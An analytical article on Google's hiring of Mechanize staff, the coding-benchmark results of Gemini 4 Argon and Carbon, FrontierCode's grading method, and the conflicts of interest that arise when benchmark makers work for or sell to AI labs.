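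The most likely explanation for the Mechanize price is that Google had a very large business to protect, was in a hurry, and faced owners who had no need to sell cheaply. Google's risk depends on how much of the money was an upfront licence fee and how much is pay that the recruits earn over several years, a split that has not been published. Google can stop paying recruits who leave, but it has already spent any upfront fee, even if Besiroglu leaves within two years, as Shazeer did.

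## Google's coding models and the remaining Mechanize (since September 2026)

On 30 September 2026, 19 days after Business Insider reported that the Mechanize deal was complete, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. It had released nothing larger than a Flash model for more than seven months. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as suited to real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. Four weeks later Google announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, and opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

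### Level on some coding tests, far behind on others

Argon was much better than Google's earlier large models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 57% on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, which is 53 percentage points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and two below GPT-6 Astra. In Google's own results, Argon beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE's repair tasks, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026).

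Other tests show much larger gaps. FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, the company that bought what was left of Windsurf. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 very long tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, with up to 20 hours allowed for each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. The website of the programming language Kotlin and the training-data company Surge AI also rank coding agents. Surge AI's sudo L7, which appears alongside its *DAYJOB*, tests whether agents have the judgement of a very senior engineer.

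| Test | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57% | – | 59% | 60% | – |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 55.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 69.9% (5.2) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 26.3% | 41.1% | 42.8% | 45.5% | 49.1% (5.2) |
| Kotlin | 55.0 | – | 70.7 | 75.3 | 73.7 (5.1) |
| sudo L7 | 16.1% | – | 31.1% | 45.6% | 32.2% (5.1) |

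The OpenAI scores are for GPT-6 Astra, not the GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI released in mid-November.

Carbon nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 but was eight points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at its second-highest setting. More effort might have raised Carbon's score, though Fable did worse at its highest setting than at its second-highest.

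*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called the model of that name state of the art at long jobs, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored higher on FrontierSWE v2. The 4.3-point gap between Carbon and Astra equals about one and a half of the 34 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could easily change it.

Argon did worse on the Kotlin test than Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.7. Argon also took 27 minutes per task, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. Both Google models ran in the command-line version of Antigravity, so the tool may explain some of the gap with other companies' models, but not why Argon trailed Flash. According to 凤凰网, Bloomberg's sources said some Google employees found that Gemini 4 didn't always work as well in practice as its benchmark scores suggested and still struggled with certain coding tasks.

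### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades a patch

FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The grader combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria, such as correct behaviour, code style and adherence to the project's conventions. Each criterion has a weight, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

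In the example of the online shop whose software deducts a discount twice, suppose the same fault affects gift cards but the bug report mentions only discount codes. A maintainer could make fixing both a blocking criterion. The other criteria might give 20% of the marks for a new test that would catch the fault. An agent that fixes both but doesn't write the test would get 80%. An agent that fixes only the fault with discount codes would get zero, even though its patch does everything requested in the bug report.

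Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the previous version averaged five attempts at each task. If two attempts at the shop task got 80% and three got zero, the average would be 32%. Argon's score of 26.3% therefore doesn't mean that it solved about a quarter of the tasks.

Cognition made the new version harder mainly by adding requirements that an agent has to work out from the existing code. It contrasts this with Terminal-Bench 4, whose instructions state exactly what the program must do. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria than the old one, and its model solutions change 89% more lines. Argon's score fell from 47.5% on version 1.1 to 26.3% on the new version, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 53.3% to 42.8%.

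That difference fits the rest of Argon's results. Argon nearly matched its rivals when the instructions were complete but did much worse on tasks that called for judgement, the kind Mechanize specialised in.

### Did the Mechanize team arrive in time?

Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, so he had at most two months before Google announced Argon and three before it announced Carbon. The engineers may have had less time. Google also needed time at the end for safety testing. It had begun training Gemini 4 by 13 August, so the recruits could hardly have influenced pretraining.

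The recruits could have worked on the later stages of training, including midtraining, their reported speciality. A team can remove bad records from the data or repair a faulty grader within days. Google could also have used licensed tasks in RL as soon as it received them, without waiting for the recruits to build more. Neither company has published the licence's start date.

The Mechanize team probably contributed little to Argon, especially since judgement remained its weak point. They are more likely to have improved Carbon, because they had another month to contribute and it scored almost 15 points higher than Argon on FrontierCode 2.0. But Carbon may also be larger or have had more training, either of which could produce the same gain. No published account appears to credit the team with an improvement in any Gemini model.

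Google's own earlier work is a more likely cause. Google had been moving researchers and computing power to coding since the start of 2026, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. By April it had a coding strike team involving co-founder Sergey Brin. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a large gain on DeepSWE, and it came out at the beginning of September, too soon for the recruits to have contributed much.

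Google also hired Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab and most recently a vice president of research at OpenAI. He announced on 26 August that he would become a vice president of research at DeepMind (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). He had even less time than Besiroglu to affect Argon, but he is senior enough to change which projects get researchers and chips. If Google's next models are much better at coding, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from his decisions and how much from the Mechanize team's work.

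A fair test of the Mechanize tasks would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with them and one without. Google could run this experiment fairly cheaply on a small model, and may have done so. Outsiders can compare only the finished models, which differ in many ways.

### Mechanize under Assadi

Little is publicly known about Mechanize since Guive Assadi took over. IT之家 reports that the company was expected to keep running its "other business" after losing the founding team, but does not specify what that business is. The phrase may mean everything that Google did not take, or it may mean that Mechanize planned to do something other than build coding tasks. The second reading is compatible with the company's founding statement, which set the goal of simulating the full range of office work.

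If about 15 of the 35 staff left and nobody replaced them, Mechanize has about 20 people. If ten of them each finished one task a week for 50 weeks, they would make 500 a year. At $20,000 a task, the top of the reported market, the company would take in $10 million, more than the $6 million it would cost to pay everyone $300,000. At $2,000 a task, it would take in $1 million. So a smaller Mechanize could survive, but only by selling expensive tasks or selling the same tasks to several customers. The company may also have kept some of Google's licence fee.

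Under the terms reported in August, Mechanize can still sell its old tasks to Google's rivals, but those tasks lose value quickly. On FrontierCode 1.1, the top and bottom models in Cognition's comparison were less than 11 points apart, and Cognition had to write harder tasks to separate them again. Mechanize needs people who can write harder training tasks, and Google hired many of those people.

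It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic now buy from Mechanize. They have two reasons to hesitate. Mechanize has lost its leader and many of its engineers, so it may produce worse tasks. An order for a particular kind of task also shows where a lab's model is weak, which would be useful information for Google.

### What happened to Scale AI

Labs took this second risk seriously in the case of Scale AI. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Kourabi and Patel reported that several other AI labs then largely stopped buying Scale's data because Meta could have seen what they were ordering.

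Scale, which made its name supplying the leading labs, survived by turning to other customers. It now builds AI applications for businesses and governments, including the US Department of Defense, and expects this work to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*. The new chief executive, Francis deSouza, says the applications add to the company's data labelling rather than replace it.

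Mechanize's position is similar in one way, because Besiroglu and his colleagues presumably know what other labs were ordering until the summer. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from passing on details, but they will still know which weaknesses they spent months studying, even if those labs leave Mechanize now.

Google reportedly owns no part of Mechanize, so rivals that place future orders with Mechanize are not paying Google, and Google has no right as a shareholder to see those orders. Meta, by contrast, owns a large part of Scale and gains when rivals buy from it. Google's rivals would still want to know whether the licence gives Google any tasks that Mechanize builds in future, and whether the two companies' engineers still work together.

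Labs have less reason to leave Mechanize than they had to leave Scale, but leaving is easier. Dozens of startups sell environments, and a lab that bought a few hundred tasks from Mechanize can buy its next batch from another. Mechanize, with perhaps 20 people, is also much less able than Scale to absorb losing a customer or to enter another market.

### A benchmark maker inside Google

Besiroglu was one of the three people who presented GBA Eval, Mechanize's test of whether an agent can write a games console emulator. He now works for Google, whose models the test ranks. Those models were near the bottom in the early results, so Google would benefit from a better score.

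He could help Google without tampering with the test. He and his colleagues could build training tasks in which a model writes emulators for other consoles. The model would get better at GBA Eval, and the improvement would be real, but it might not extend to other software. Anyone who took the score as a measure of general coding ability would then overestimate the model. Any lab could do the same, though the people who designed the test know best which skills earn points.

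A maintainer could also influence the ranking through small decisions, such as how much weight to give each section or whether to rerun a failed attempt. It is unclear who maintains GBA Eval today. The post introducing it had two other authors, Yang and Erdil, and neither has been publicly identified as having gone to Google.

The conflict of interest predates the deal. Mechanize was already selling training tasks to leading labs when it published the benchmark, so it may have been ranking its own customers.

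Because Mechanize published the test, outsiders can give an agent the same job and compare its emulator with Mesen2, the open-source reference. If the leaderboard gave Google credit for frames that didn't match, somebody could show it. But every lab can also train on a published test, so a high score could be graded correctly and still overstate a model's ability.

Epoch AI also displays the scores on its own website, but it takes them from the GBA Eval leaderboard, so an error there would appear in both places. Epoch's copy would still make it harder to change old results unnoticed. Epoch is not fully independent either, since Besiroglu co-founded it before leaving in 2025.

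As with GBA Eval, the companies behind some other benchmarks have a stake in the results. Surge sells data to AI labs and ranks their models, and Cognition ranks its own model on FrontierCode. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the model scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of Grok 4.6. Cognition could have chosen tasks that suited its model, even unintentionally.

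The results of version 2.0 are good evidence against deliberate favouritism. Cognition published them even though SWE-2 fell to 23.9%, behind Argon, which it had beaten on the old version. Outside maintainers also write the tasks and decide what counts as an acceptable patch. But according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the company's own researchers review every task, so the maintainers don't have complete control.

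The best protection is to compare tests made by people with different interests. If a future Gemini model scores much higher than earlier ones on GBA Eval and also on FrontierCode, ProgramBench and the Kotlin test, it has probably become better at programming. If only its GBA Eval score rises, Google more likely trained it to write emulators.
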